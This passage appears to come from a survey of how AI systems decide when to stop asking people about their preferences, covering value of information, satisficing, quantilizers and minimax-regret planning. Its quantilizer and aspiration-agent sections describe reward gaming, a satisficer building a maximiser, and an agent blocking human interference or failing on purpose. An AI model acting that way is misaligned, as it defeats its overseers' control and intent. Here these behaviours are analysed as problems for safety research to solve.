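In a model with 108 outcomes, a few questions were enough to make the average loss small. But at the looser tolerance, at least one recommendation fell short of the woman's best strategy by 0.28, more than a quarter of the whole scale. The rule allows this because it limits only the average loss. The tighter tolerance cut the worst loss by about two thirds but required roughly two and a half times as many questions. Both worst losses come from only 51 women, and a larger group could well include someone who loses more.

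The program's predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so its errors tended to make it ask too many questions. The questions were also fairly easy to answer. On average, the probability in the first gamble was 0.41 from the point where the woman would have been indifferent, and the average distance over 20 questions was 0.21. The program could avoid hard questions because it searched for the point where its recommendation would change, which is seldom where the woman is undecided.

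### Looking more than one question ahead

The formula for value of information assumes that the system will act straight after the next answer. This can make a useful question look worthless, as in the music example.

Boutilier's remedy treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the person's utility function, which never changes. Each question gives a clue to it and has a cost, and each final decision ends the process. Leaving out a discount on later rewards, the value of holding posterior P is the larger of two numbers:

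- acting now: the best average value under P;
- asking: the maximum, over all questions q, of −cost(q) + the sum, over all answers r, of P(r) × the value of holding the posterior after r.

The value of the later posterior includes the option of asking again, so calculating it requires considering every series of questions that might follow. A one-step rule replaces this value with the value of acting immediately on that posterior.

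Boutilier gives an example in which this is decisive. Six outcomes are arranged in a circle. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes, each worth 0.9 to 1, and dislikes the other four, each worth 0 to 0.1. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the person likes. The system can choose one of six gambles, each with an even chance of producing either member of one pair, or a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

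The right gamble is worth 0.95, but a gamble chosen blindly is worth only 0.35, so at first the safe outcome is best. Suppose the system asks whether the person likes one particular outcome. A yes leaves two possible pairs, and the better gamble is then worth 0.725, which is less than the safe outcome. A no leaves four pairs and worse gambles. Since neither answer changes the decision, the question has a one-step value of zero. The same is true of every other question, so the one-step rule takes the safe outcome without asking anything. But at most three truthful answers are needed to identify the pair. Each question reduces the payoff by 0.02, so the system would lose at most 0.06 to gain 0.2, and Boutilier's program did ask.

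The cap on the gain from questioning gives some protection against this mistake. The expected loss of the safe outcome is 0.2, ten times the cost of a question, so there is still something to gain. If the system's probabilities are right, it should ask when some question's one-step value exceeds its cost, and stop when the expected loss of its best option is below the cost of the cheapest question. These two easy calculations settle many cases, and the system has to look further ahead only when neither condition holds. A fixed tolerance below 0.2 would also keep the system from stopping here, but one-step value would not help it choose a question, since the value is zero for all of them.

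Full look-ahead takes a lot of computation. Boutilier could only approximate it. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, most of the preparation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time, though the program then chose each action in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was so rough that the program often looped or asked nonsensical questions. Vendrov and colleagues, among others, use the one-step calculation because it is simpler.

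### Information about the weights

Roboticists often value questions by how much they reveal about the reward function, whether or not it affects a decision. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, measure this in bits and subtract a cost for each question. Their robot stops when the result is negative for every question it could ask. The expected information in an answer is

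the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about it, averaged over w.

The second term keeps the robot from asking questions that people can't answer. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might know only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. It could try to halve that range by asking a person to compare 4.9 with 5.1, but nobody can tell those speeds apart, so the answer would be close to random. Bıyık and colleagues show that a popular older method, which picks the question expected to remove the most possible weights, can give its highest score to a comparison between two identical movements.

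Their formula does not include the options the robot will eventually choose from. If the dinner robot already knows that w is at least 0.5, and therefore that A is best, asking whether w is above 0.75 cannot change its choice. The answer would still provide a full bit of information, so the robot would ask if the question's cost was below one bit. Vendrov and colleagues make the same objection to using information gain in recommender systems, where often only a small part of what a system could learn is relevant to the recommendation.

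In Boutilier's circle, by contrast, choosing questions by information works better than using the one-step value of information. Asking whether the person likes a particular outcome yields about 0.92 bits, so the robot asks a useful question that it would have skipped under the one-step rule. But after finding the pair, it may keep asking exactly how much the person likes each outcome, even though the answers can no longer change its choice.

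Learning the weights for their own sake makes most sense when the robot doesn't know what its future tasks will be. The weight on safety may not matter when the robot carries plates tonight, but it may matter when the robot carries soup tomorrow. A designer who can list the likely tasks could average the value of information over them. Otherwise, information gain in bits is a reasonable substitute, although it is even harder to decide how many bits a question must gain to be worth asking than how much reward.

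*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tests the stopping rule in four simulated environments. The experimenters set the general level of the cost by simulating 100 users and noting when learning levelled off. The rule then stopped close to the point where information minus cost was highest. This confirms that the rule optimises its own measure, but it does not show whether the extra information made the robots behave better.

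### When the question is also the recommendation

An online shop can sometimes let the customer decide when to stop. It shows a few products, and the customer either buys one or says which they like best. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, prove that, under quite general conditions, the best set to recommend is also the best question to ask. Under those conditions, the shop does not have to choose between showing the products most likely to please the customer now and showing those that reveal most about their taste.

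The value of a set of options as a menu is the average value of what the person picks from it. Its value as a question is the average value of what the system would recommend after seeing the pick. The second value is at least as high as the first because the system can always recommend the item picked.

With a uniform prior and truthful answers, people with a w above 2/7 pick A from the menu of A and C, and the rest pick C, so the menu is worth about 10.29. The same pair is worth about 10.898 as a question, because when someone picks C, the robot can infer that their w is below 2/7 and give them B, which suits them better. Replacing C with B on the menu raises the menu's value to 10.9, slightly more than the original question's, because the person can take B exactly when it is better for them.

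The general proof makes the same replacement, swapping each item on a menu for whatever the system would recommend if the person picked that item. The new menu is worth at least as much as the old question, since a person who can choose freely does at least as well as one who gets a fixed recommendation for each answer. So no question of a given size is worth more than the best menu of that size. Since any set is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a menu, the best menu must also be the best question.

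The shop can therefore show its best menu at every step and let the customer end the search by taking something. The result also holds for minimax regret, with worst cases in place of averages. It holds almost unchanged if people err with a constant probability, and approximately if they err as in the Bradley-Terry model. But it covers only systems that look one question ahead, and it assumes that the person is present and can choose from the menu, so a robot alone with the plates still needs its own stopping rule.

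The result also saves computing time. With 506 products, finding the best question directly took two weeks, while finding the best menu took two days. Repeating the replacement step until the menu stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, but this method isn't guaranteed to find the best menu. Vendrov and colleagues handle much larger catalogues by letting product features vary continuously, then moving to the nearest real products.

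### Language models that ask for clarification

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-step rule to an assistant deciding whether to ask a user for more detail. A request to book a flight to London, for example, doesn't specify price, departure time or layovers. The assistant could ask a fixed number of questions or ask until its confidence passes a threshold, but neither rule depends on how much a mistake would matter. The paper covers single requests rather than the training of a reward model, though each user in its flight-booking task has a hidden reward function over eight features.

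The language model first gives a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and how they would change those probabilities. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. The method needs no tuning for each task, but it needs numbers for the value of success and the penalty for asking.

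Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing games, flight booking and online shopping, with the older models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game the agent had to identify an animal among 100, for a reward of 1. In another it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. At the same cost per question, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. Overall, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table gives the scores for Gemini on the two guessing games together, where the experimenters could choose the best alternative afresh at each cost:

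| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost, the method did worse than asking nothing, which was the best alternative. With correct probabilities this could happen only by chance, because an agent that asks only when it expects a net gain does at least as well on average as one that acts at once. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases, where the reward, and therefore the calculated value of each question, was ten times as high.

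*CATWAY* (2026), on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, states the same dependence as a formal condition. If the robot's probabilities are the true posterior, asking is the best choice exactly when the answer reduces the expected cost of the decision by more than the question costs. An agent with wrong probabilities can follow this rule exactly and still ask needless questions, or fail to ask when it should.

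*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) introduces an agent that makes the same comparison and asks only if the value of asking, after costs, is higher than the value of acting immediately. The experiments test it against a version that seeks information for its own sake, as Bıyık's robots do, and one that asks until its uncertainty has fallen by a set proportion. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask for clarification.

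The answer to a question can also change what an agent is permitted to do, so *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) tracks the agent's authorisation as well as its beliefs. An assistant may be almost certain that its user wants the cheaper flight and still need approval before spending their money. The answer would hardly change its estimate of what the user wants, so a calculation based only on that estimate would give the question almost no value.

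## Satisficing: stop when an option is good enough

Minimax regret and expected loss both compare an option with the best one available, so the system must work out the best option under each reward function it still considers possible. Someone selling a house can't make that comparison, because they don't know what offers they will get next month. They usually decide on a price they would be happy with and sell to the first buyer who meets it.

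In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people set an aspiration level, the value an option must reach to count as good enough, then look at options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. He later named this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". The standard theory of rational choice expects people to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes on one scale and often give each a probability as well. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in a choice of any complexity. Satisficing needs only one test for both stopping and acting, because the option that ends the search is the one the person takes.

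Satisficing can greatly reduce the number of options to examine. Simon tried it on two chess positions in which there were about 10²⁴ legal sequences for the next eight moves by each player. He had to examine fewer than 100 because he was looking for a clearly good line of play instead of the best one.

Simon argues that someone selling a house seldom has offers of $16,000 and $25,000 at once, so they must accept or refuse $16,000 before they know whether a better offer will come. He is answering the objection that any sensible seller prefers $25,000, even if both prices are satisfactory.

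### Where the aspiration level comes from

If the seller knows the odds of future offers, they can calculate the best level. Suppose they get one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and they have to accept the third if they reject the first two. The third offer averages $15,000, so on the second day they should accept anything higher. Waiting for the second day is then worth $16,250 on average, so on the first day they should accept anything above that.

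A seller who sets their levels this way is maximising expected value. Simon accepts that satisficing can coincide with optimisation that includes the cost of searching, but points out that people rarely know the costs and odds needed to optimise this way. His typical seller starts with a high price, watches what offers come in and adjusts the price without calculating any probabilities. He suggests that the acceptable level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. People may also respond to scarcity by looking for new options.

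Simon also allows a separate level for each thing that matters. This helps someone who can't say how much salary would make up for a bad climate, or a group whose members want different things. Separate levels can remove the need to learn weights. If the person asks the dinner robot for a speed score of at least 10 and a safety score of at least 2, only C (the half-full trays) qualifies, whatever w is. But the person has to make the trade-off themselves when they choose the levels. If they raise the safety level to 3, no method qualifies.

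### Four rules that share the name

The house seller knows what they want but not what they will be offered, whereas the dinner robot knows its three methods but not what they are worth to the person. The robot can't simply check whether a method reaches the aspiration level, so it also needs a way to deal with its uncertainty about w. People have used the word "satisficing" for at least four different ways of doing this.

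| Rule | What it promises | What the designer must supply | The robot before any questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed value | The option reaches the aspiration level under every reward function in the feasible set | An aspiration level | Level 5: stops and picks B |
| Regret tolerance | The option's max regret is within the tolerance | A tolerance | Tolerance 1: keeps asking |
| Loss probability | The option's regret is probably within the tolerance | A tolerance, a required probability and a prior | Tolerance 1, probability 0.9: keeps asking |
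| Robust satisficing | The option reaches the aspiration level despite the largest possible error in an estimate | An aspiration level, an estimate and a measure of error | Level 7, estimate w = 0.5: picks A |

If the robot must guarantee a value of at least 5, B (one piece at a time) qualifies because it is worth 6 to everybody. The robot chooses B without asking anything, and a person in a great hurry gets 14 less than their best option would have given them. The guarantee is still met, because it covers only the value of B and not how much better another option might have been.

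If the level is too high, the robot could ask questions forever. For example, when the level is 7 and w is 0.2, no method is worth more than 6, so none qualifies. Satisficing works best when an outside constraint, such as a deadline or a budget, sets the level.

A regret tolerance is measured against the best available option, so some option always has zero regret once the system knows enough. A pure satisficer uses the same stopping test as minimax regret but takes any option that passes. With a tolerance of 6, both A and C pass, since their maximum regrets are 6 and 5. A satisficing robot that checks A first will take it, while minimax regret picks C.

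The loss-probability rule lets the system ignore unlikely reward functions. Suppose the robot needs a probability of at least 0.9 that its regret is no more than 1, and every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regret of A (the full tray) exceeds 1 only if w is below 0.25, so A stays within the limit with probability 0.75. B does so with probability 0.35 and C with probability of about 0.20. None of these reaches 0.9, so the robot has to keep asking, whereas a tolerance of 1 on expected loss let it stop at once.

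In other cases this rule is more permissive, because it puts no limit on the loss in the remaining 10%. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that A is best, but in the other 5% of cases choosing A would smash a family heirloom, a loss of 600. A still passes, even though its expected loss is 30.

Robust satisficing comes from info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for problems where nobody can give probabilities or even firm bounds. It starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong that estimate could be before an option falls short:

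robustness of x = the largest h for which V(x, w) reaches the aspiration level at every w within h of the estimate.

The system takes the option with the greatest robustness. With an estimate of 0.5 and a level of 7, A still qualifies if the estimate is too high by up to 0.15, C qualifies if it is too high by up to about 0.12, and B never qualifies. If the level drops to 5, B qualifies however wrong the estimate is, so the system chooses B. The designer can therefore change the system's choice just by changing the level.

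The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that the theory claims to handle severe uncertainty but only examines the neighbourhood of a guess. If w is actually 0.1, A is worth 2, and its robustness of 0.15 around the guess of 0.5 does not extend that far. The objection loses its force if the person's answers have confined w to a narrow range. Once an option's robustness covers the whole feasible set, the option also meets the guaranteed-value rule.

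Small differences in wording also matter for agents that learn by trial and error. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) turns Simon's rule into a policy that takes the action with the highest average reward if that average is above the aspiration level, and otherwise picks an action at random. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, compare several versions of the goal. The agent explores only a finite number of times under one version but never stops exploring under another.

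### A robot that decides when it has seen enough

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) applies the loss-probability rule to robots that learn from demonstrations instead of comparisons. A person shows the robot what to do in one situation after another, and after each demonstration the robot checks whether it needs more. It computes a posterior over reward functions from the demonstrations by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose good actions, much as the Bradley-Terry model assumes that they usually prefer the better option.

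The robot measures its regret as a fraction of the gap between the best policy and a random one:

normalised regret = (value of the best policy − value of the robot's policy) / (value of the best policy − value of a random policy).

A score of 0 means the robot's policy is as good as possible, and a score of 1 means it is no better than acting at random. People can then set the tolerance as a percentage, without knowing what a unit of reward means.

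After each demonstration, the robot draws a large sample of reward functions from the posterior and computes the normalised regret of its current policy under each one. The 95th percentile of these regrets is the policy's 95% value-at-risk, a measure from finance. If it is within the tolerance, the regret is acceptable with a probability of at least 95%, and the robot can stop.

A small sample may underestimate the percentile, so the robot builds in a margin. With 100 samples, it uses the 99th smallest regret instead of the 95th, because the 99th has at least a 95% chance of being above the true percentile.

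Trinh and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings: a grid of coloured squares, a road with traffic, a lunar lander, and a room with a pit of lava. They compared it with two simpler stopping rules. Under one, the robot stops when its policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and under the other, it stops when its policy correctly predicts demonstrations set aside for testing.

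In the grid and road settings, the value-at-risk rule was almost always correct about whether the robot had seen enough demonstrations, and it needed at least 25% fewer than the rule with the test set. Stopping once the policy settled took slightly fewer demonstrations than value-at-risk but was wrong much more often. A policy can stay the same because the last few demonstrations contained the same information. In the other two settings, value-at-risk needed the fewest demonstrations of the three rules.

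Under older guarantees for this kind of learning, two methods would need about 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations to get normalised regret down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. On a small grid, the value-at-risk bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. However, this bound holds only if the prior and the model of the person are about right, whereas the older bounds don't depend on a prior. In an experiment with deliberately bad demonstrations, the rate at which the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were bad.

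Sometimes the person already has a policy that works and wants to know only whether the robot's is better. The robot can then compute a lower bound on its percentage improvement over the existing policy and stop when the bound reaches, say, 20%. This is closer to Simon's idea, because the robot no longer has to compare its policy with the best possible one. This stopping rule was about as accurate as the regret version. At higher targets, most of its errors were requests for more demonstrations when the robot's policy was already good enough.

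Trinh and colleagues also tried the regret version with 11 people, at a tolerance of 0.3. Participants had to demonstrate what to do in 22% of the grid's squares, compared with 45% and 64% under the two simpler rules. On the road, the figures were 25%, 69% and 60%. Participants rated the regret version's policies slightly higher, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, probably because people chose informative situations to demonstrate, while the simulated teacher picked them at random.

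### A 10% chance of losing more than 5%

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek apply the same kind of rule to comparisons. Their system helps a person choose from a list of alternatives by asking how many times better one is than another. After each answer, it estimates a score for every alternative and ranks them. It then asks the person to compare the top alternative with the highest-ranked one they haven't yet compared it with.

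The person chooses how much they are willing to lose, for example 5% of the best alternative's score. For each rival, the system calculates the probability that it beats the leader by more than this:

probability for rival j = F(−(g + 0.051) / (s√R)).

Here g is the logarithm of the leader's estimated score divided by the rival's, and 0.051 is the 5% tolerance on the same logarithmic scale. The typical size of the person's errors is s, which the system estimates from a prior and from how consistent the answers are. F is the distribution function of Student's t, which allows for uncertainty about s. R measures how indirectly the answers connect the two alternatives, and equals the electrical resistance between them if each comparison were a one-ohm resistor. The system adds up the probabilities for all rivals and stops when the total is 10% or less. This total can't be lower than the probability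 of losing more than 5% to at least one rival, so the system tends to ask too many questions rather than too few.

An example with seven drinks shows how the person's answers affect the bound. The first six comparisons rank water highest. Coffee and soda each score half as much as water, and tea, beer and milk each score a quarter as much. With a tolerance of zero, so that any wrong choice counts, coffee and soda each add 7.4% to the bound. Tea adds 4.1%, but milk adds 7.4% despite having the same score, because milk is linked to water through four answers and tea through only two, and each answer may be wrong. The bound is initially 35%. It falls to 5% after the system asks the person to compare water with tea and then water with beer. The system then stops, having used eight of the 21 possible comparisons.

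Calvo Pascual and Mazurek simulated larger problems with a 5% tolerance and capped the number of comparisons after the opening set at twice the number of alternatives. An error size of 0.15 means a typical answer is off by about 16%, and 0.5 means about 65%.

| Alternatives | Size of errors | Average comparisons asked | Average loss | Runs stopped by the bound | Share of those with a loss above 5% |
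|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 14.0 of 22 | 0.43% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 16.4 of 22 | 1.59% | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 18.2 of 22 | 3.47% | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20.2 of 30 | 0.42% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 23.7 of 30 | 1.71% | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 26.6 of 30 | 3.57% | 28% | 9.5% |

Of the runs that the bound stopped, at most 9.5% had a loss above 5%, just within the guaranteed limit of 10%. But the bound stopped only 28–70% of runs. The rest reached the cap, so the system had to recommend an option without having met its standard. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek therefore have the system tell the person why it stopped.

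These results depend on a cautious prior, centred on errors of about 0.6. With a prior centred on 0.3 and real errors of 0.5, the system stopped too early. The loss then exceeded 5% in 17.1–17.7% of the runs that the bound stopped. Rounding the answers to a standard scale, as questionnaires do, made little difference in the two cases tested. Nobody has tested the method with real people, who may get tired or be influenced by the order of the questions.

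Calvo Pascual and Mazurek compared the stopping rule with asking a fixed number of questions at least as large as the rule's average, and the two methods found the best alternative about equally often. With the cautious prior, the stopping rule was clearly better in one of six scenarios. Its main practical advantage is that nobody has to know in advance how many questions a person will need.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also worked out, without using probabilities, when an alternative that has beaten every other in direct comparison is certain to come first after the person has compared every pair. It might not come first, because the person's answers may be inconsistent. With 11 alternatives, even one that beats every rival by nine to one is certain to stay first only if the person's inconsistency is below about a third of the usual limit. In simulated problems with 11 or more alternatives,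 at most 0.2% of direct winners met the condition for certainty, though across all the simulated problems between 83% and 96% of direct winners did stay first.

### Quantilizers

Both of these systems satisfice only when deciding whether to stop. Trinh's robot then follows the policy that is best under the most probable reward function, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's system recommends the alternative with the highest estimated score. Some AI safety researchers want systems to satisfice when choosing how to act as well, because they worry that a system that maximizes a learned reward will find actions that the reward wrongly scores highly.

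Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is one proposal. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as how often people take each action. It ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps a top share such as the best 10%, and picks one of those at random in proportion to how common it is.

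Suppose people clear the table with method A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, and the robot has learned that w is 0.5. A has the highest value, followed by C and then B. A quantilizer that keeps the top half of the distribution picks A 20% of the time and C 80%. If the learned reward doesn't account for full trays ruining the plates, the quantilizer takes that risk twice as often as a person would, and a maximiser takes it every time.

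The general guarantee follows from the same arithmetic. If the quantilizer keeps the top fraction q, it can take any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Let D(a) and Q(a) be the probabilities of action a under the base distribution and the quantilizer, and let c(a) be the harm it does that the learned reward leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, then

the sum, over all a, of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × the sum, over all a, of D(a) × c(a).

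The expected hidden harm is thus at most 10 times that of ordinary human behaviour if the quantilizer keeps the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it keeps the top 1%. Taylor proved that no other rule gets more expected reward under the same limit.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that the guarantee needs a limit on how far the learned reward can undervalue an action. Without that limit, ordinary behaviour could include terrible actions and still look harmless on average, because large hidden benefits from other actions made up for them. The quantilizer might keep only the terrible actions, so the only safe choice is to copy the base distribution exactly.

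Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a two-dimensional walking robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to move forward without falling. The maximiser learned to lean over and fall. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than the maximiser on the real objective.

The quantilizers did less well when compared with plain imitation of the human players. In the walking task, imitating only the top 1% of attempts worked much better than imitating all of them, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee doesn't account for two sources of error that arise in practice: a quantilizer has only a sample of human behaviour, and it learns to imitate the best part of that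 sample imperfectly.

MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% at each of five steps, a harmful sequence of five actions can become up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. The designer can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a whole policy at once, though there are usually far too many policies to list and rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a version of this problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximising.

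### Which acceptable option?

A satisficing rule doesn't determine which acceptable option the system will take. If w is 0.5 and the aspiration level is 5, all three dinner methods qualify, and the rule allows the robot to take the one a maximiser would take. MIRI's more worrying objection is that a capable satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job, because that could be a very effective way to reach its aspiration level. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if its base distribution gives such an action almost no weight, so its safety depends heavily on whoever chose that distribution.

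Aspiration-based agents have explicit criteria for choosing among acceptable options. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has no reward function. Instead, it is given several measurable quantities and a set of acceptable totals, and its expected totals must fall inside that set. For example, someone might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each.

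Suppose the dinner robot's aspiration is an average speed score of exactly 10. It could meet this by picking A half the time and B half the time, or by picking C with probability 10/13 and B otherwise. The second policy never uses the full tray, and its average safety score is almost the same, about 2.9 instead of 3. A designer who is worried about full trays can therefore tell the robot to prefer it. Under the second policy, the speed on any single evening will still be 13 or 0, because the aspiration covers only the average. Dima and colleagues suggest a preference for low variance to reduce such swings.

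Over many steps, the agent keeps track of which average totals it can still reach. After each action it sets a new aspiration for the rest of the task, chosen so that the averages over all possible outcomes still fall in the original set. Dima and colleagues prove that this always works if the original aspiration is feasible. The proof assumes that the agent knows the probability of every outcome and can never return to an earlier situation.

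Their proposed safety criteria include staying close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people, and avoiding situations in which the agent could severely disrupt its surroundings if it malfunctioned. They advise having the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely, because maximising any of these criteria could bring back the original problem.

*Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, a post from SatisfIA, the research project behind the method, makes the wider case for such agents. People have never agreed on what a good world would look like, and even if they did, it might be impossible to write their values down as a formula or to check that a machine was following it. The project therefore adopts the working hypothesis that no advanced AI should maximise any function of the state of the world. The post describes the work as exploratory and without clear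 conclusions, and it excludes the problem of an agent that causes others to maximise.

A modest goal doesn't rule out drastic means. An agent that aims to complete a task with at least 95% probability may find that the surest way is to prevent people from interfering. Capping the target probability at, say, 97% removes its reason to make success certain. But the agent could still average 96% by interfering with people on some occasions and failing on purpose on others. Only the safety criteria would count against that plan.

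## What a worst-case guarantee costs in questions and computation

A system that limits its worst possible loss has to check reward functions that the person probably doesn't have. Critics of minimax regret say that this takes more questions than people will answer and more computation than is practical. The rental car and auction problems involved single choices, and the number of questions and amount of computation were manageable. Policies are harder to handle because each one contains a choice for every situation the system may meet. With only ten situations and five possible actions in each, there are almost ten million policies.

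### Planning for a person whose preferences stay the same

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies minimax regret to Markov decision processes, the standard model of acting step by step. Such a process has a set of states and a set of actions. Each action in each state earns a reward and has a given probability of leading to each possible next state. Later rewards count for less. In Regan and Boutilier's version, the system knows these probabilities but has only bounds on the rewards.

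A system that knew the rewards could use dynamic programming, finding the best action at the last step and then working backwards one step at a time. This method fails for minimax regret because the worst case at one step may require different rewards from the worst case at another.

Suppose the dinner robot has to clear three courses for someone whose w could be anything from 0 to 1. For a single course, C (half-full trays) has the smallest max regret, 5, so a step-by-step planner uses C three times, and the person could lose 15. Using A for two courses and B for the third is better, because it loses at most 14 under any one value of w. The planner rejects this plan because it adds up the worst case for each course, 6 + 6 + 14 = 26. But A loses 6 only if w is 0 and B loses 14 only if w is 1, so the total of 26 could occur only if an adversary changed the person's preferences between courses.

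Regan and Boutilier represent each policy by its visitation frequencies, which lets them plan all the steps together. The frequency f(s, a) is the average number of times a system following the policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. If each evening counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a robot that is in the same state every evening and always takes the same action has a frequency of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, for that pair.

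The value of a policy is then each reward multiplied by its frequency, added up over all states and actions, or r·f for short. This is the same weighted sum as in the dinner example, with rewards in place of weights and frequencies in place of feature scores. The max regret of a policy is

MR(f) = the maximum, over all reward functions r in the feasible set and all policies g, of r·g − r·f.

The same r multiplies the frequencies of every step, so the adversary has to keep to one set of preferences throughout.

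Not every list of frequencies describes a possible policy. Visits to a state have to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

the sum, over all a, of f(s′, a) = P(start in s′) + γ × the sum, over all s and a, of P(s′ | s, a) × f(s, a),

where γ is the discount, 0.9 in the example. These constraints are linear, which keeps the planning problem manageable. They also allow policies that choose at random, so the resulting guarantee covers a policy's average value, and a single run can lose more.

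The formulation requires known transition probabilities. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines the same regret for a finite list of decision processes that may differ in both transitions and rewards. When the transitions differ, a policy has different frequencies in each process.

To find the best policy, Regan and Boutilier use the same device as for the rental cars, a short list of threats that grows only when necessary. Each entry on the list is a reward function rᵢ together with a rival policy gᵢ. A master problem finds the policy f that does best against the list:

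minimise δ,
subject to rᵢ·gᵢ − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for every pair on the list,
and to the constraints that make f a possible policy.

The adversary then looks for a pair that would cause a loss greater than δ. If it finds one, the system adds the pair to the list and solves the master problem again. If not, the loss is guaranteed to be at most δ.

### Finding a good policy and proving that it is good

In the experiments, the system asked only whether the reward for a given action in a given state was at least b. With b at the midpoint of the reward's current range, either answer halves the range. To choose which reward to ask about, the system multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often its current policy would collect that reward, then picks the largest product. It would therefore ask about a reward with a width of 3 and a frequency of 5 before one with a width of 10 and a frequency of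 1.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. The system found near-optimal policies in fewer than 50 questions, but needed nearly 100 to prove that a policy was optimal. At that point, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, compared with 15.6% when the system always asked about the reward with the widest range.

These results answer part of the criticism, because a worst-case guarantee does not require the system to learn most of the reward function. But proving that the policy was good took about twice as many questions as finding it, and Wang and Boutilier's bidding program had a similar delay. Proof takes more questions because the system has to rule out a better rival under every reward function that still fits the answers, whereas the policy's quality depends only on the person's actual rewards.

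A person willing to do without the proof could have skipped about half the questions, but the system had no way to determine when to stop. A designer could set a limit of 50 questions because that was enough in earlier tests, but would then be relying on an average over past problems. An expected-loss rule makes that kind of reliance explicit and can stop early if its prior is accurate.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that the usual minimax-regret approach gives a regret bound once the questions are answered, but no advance limit on how many questions it will take to reach a chosen bound. Halving the largest gap does provide such a limit, but it wastes many questions.

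A larger problem, on allocating servers, had 900 unknown rewards. The system queried roughly 12% of them (108) when it used minimax regret and 68% (612) when it used maximin.

Part of the reason may be that many answers don't change the maximin policy. Visitation frequencies are never negative, so when each reward is bounded separately, every policy does worst when all the rewards are at their lower bounds. The maximin policy is therefore the one that is optimal for those rewards. If the person says that a reward is below b, only its upper bound changes, and the maximin policy stays the same. Under minimax regret, the same answer can eliminate a rival policy that depended on a high value for that reward.

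Simulated people who never made a mistake answered all the questions in these experiments, and the questions were about single rewards, not comparisons. A real person would have to judge whether one action in one state is worth at least, for example, 6.5 points, which assumes they have a sense of what a point is. A comparison between two courses of action is easier to understand, and the same programs can use it, but it constrains a combination of rewards instead of halving the range of one. The counts of 50 and 100 questions therefore may not apply when real people answer comparisons.

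### Where the computing time goes

In 2009 Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. With every known exact method, the running time can grow very rapidly with the problem's size. The master problem is an ordinary linear program, so the hard part is computing the adversary's best response.

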